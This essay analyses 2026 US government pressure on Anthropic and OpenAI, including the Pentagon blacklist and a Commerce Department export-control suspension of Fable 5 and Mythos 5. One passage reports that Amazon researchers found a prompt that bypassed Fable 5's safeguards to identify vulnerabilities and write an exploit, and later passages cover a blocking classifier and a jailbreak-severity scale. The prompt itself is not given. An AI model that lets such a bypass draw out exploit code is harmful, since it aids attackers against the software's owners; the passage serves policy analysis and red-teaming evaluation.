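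Anthropic kept working with the security services after the Pentagon blacklisted it. By April the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, and Amodei had discussed further collaboration at the White House. When an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in one military operation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object. Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it cared about two particular limits, but not that it was reluctant to do military work in general.

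### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

The department acted under export-control law, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It uses the same power to restrict chip sales to China. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which is why the order affected Anthropic's staff. Courts can imprison people for up to 20 years for wilful violations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls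 of its kind.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It said the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply with the order but disagreed with it. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

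Amazon raised the concern after its researchers found a prompt that got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested the technique and said that many weaker models could find the same flaws. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

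On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

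### The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, including the most capable, Sol, to about 20 organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request. According to The Next Web (2026), officials approved access customer by customer. Altman said he favoured extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Sol became available to the public on 9 July.

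Officials denied that OpenAI had needed their approval. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", citing an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI releases. But ten days after that order, the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Lutnick had said his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that refusing a request might lead to an order.

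| | Pentagon's demand to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Commerce Department's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None at first | None | Binding |
| Expected cost of saying no | Lost contracts and a possible blacklist | Uncertain, perhaps an order like Anthropic's | Fines and prosecution |
| Company's response | Refused | Agreed | Obeyed while objecting |
| Evidence of the company's priorities | Strong | Weak | Almost none |

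### Where demands and orders overlap

The inequality for refusing a demand also applies to an order. A company that obeys shows only that it would rather comply than face the expected penalty. When the penalty includes prison, that is true both of companies that care a lot about safety and of companies that don't care at all, so obedience doesn't show which kind a company is. The same holds for a severe enough threat, even one without legal force.

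Hegseth's threat came close to this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services and do business with the military. If they had obeyed the announced ban literally, Anthropic would have lost its main cloud partners. A company that gave in to such a threat could fairly say it had been constrained, at least if it believed the government would carry the threat out. Anthropic's refusal is informative because one would expect a company under so much pressure to give in.

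The US District Court for the Northern District of California drew a related distinction between contractual and "sovereign power". The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, as any customer can, and it uses contractual power when it ends a contract. But it used sovereign power when it tried to stop private companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A demand is therefore more like an order when a government threatens to use powers that an ordinary customer lacks.

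The appeals court's ruling could make such threats more credible. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the government may now be able to designate American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, even if they have no hostile intent. If the ruling stands, the next company to accept the Pentagon's terms will have a stronger case that it was constrained. However, the upheld designation covers only defence work, so a company with few military customers could still refuse without losing much business.

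Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon is limited evidence of its safety priorities, because the suit could have recovered billions of dollars in business and a company that cared only about profit might have sued too. Anthropic differs from such a company in that it sued without first offering to drop its limits. However, it was open to some kind of compromise, since the two sides were still exchanging draft contract language in March and Michael wrote that they were "very close".

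There is no known lawsuit over the June directive, but this doesn't show that Anthropic secretly agreed with it. The main export-control statute shields the department's decisions from much of the usual court review, and negotiation restored the models in 18 days. A lawsuit would also have served Anthropic's interest in selling Fable 5, so it would have been weak evidence that the company cared about safety.

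### Whether the directive made the models safer

The one definite change the directive produced was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to screen requests. Anthropic said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If weaker models could already do everything the technique allowed, as Anthropic says, blocking it gave the public little extra protection.

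Most of the evidence for that judgement comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Even the US government testers' view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" is public only through Anthropic's account. But the government has not published evidence that the technique was dangerous. FAR.AI found in July that Fable 5 withstood its attacks, but Anthropic had added the new classifier by then, so the result doesn't show how much the directive contributed. Running the same attacks on the June version would help answer the question.

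A short suspension may still have been reasonable. Officials had just learned that someone could get around the safeguards of an unusually capable model, and comparing it with other models took time. But the suspension also harmed security, because organisations using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access to it for two weeks. Companies may become less willing to report minor jailbreaks if doing so can get a product taken off the market.

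The directive's longer-term effects could be more useful. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Not all of this was new, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The directive may have sped up cooperation that would have grown anyway.

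### Which risks the government cared about

Anthropic's work after the directive concentrated on hacking. It published a draft scale, covering only cyberattacks, that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how much they help an attacker, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to use and to find. Anthropic also promised to provide staff for "shared government priorities" and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

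The draft scale favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. It gives a 0 to any jailbreak that adds nothing to what an attacker can already do with other tools, however well the jailbreak works. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would probably have scored 0, and a government using the scale would have had no reason to suspend the models. Measuring added danger is sensible, but it makes a developer's score depend on how careless its competitors have been, as with DeepSeek's release tiers.

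The directive probably strengthened a focus on hacking that Anthropic already had. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the model's safeguards. It was already discussing the coming executive order with officials, so some of this may have been early compliance. Anthropic has also published work on Fable 5's biology safeguards, which suggests that hacking did not take up all of its effort. Figures for staff and computing power by type of risk, before and after June, would show whether other safety work lost resources.

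The Pentagon dispute is clearer evidence that security policy prioritises some risks over others. In February the government punished Anthropic for keeping limits on what American officials could do with Claude, and in June it made the company tighten limits on what hackers could do with a closely related model. Both limits reduce risks to the public, but officials supported only those that did not restrict them. A developer that follows the government's priorities may therefore become very good at stopping foreign hackers while doing little about the government's misuse of AI.
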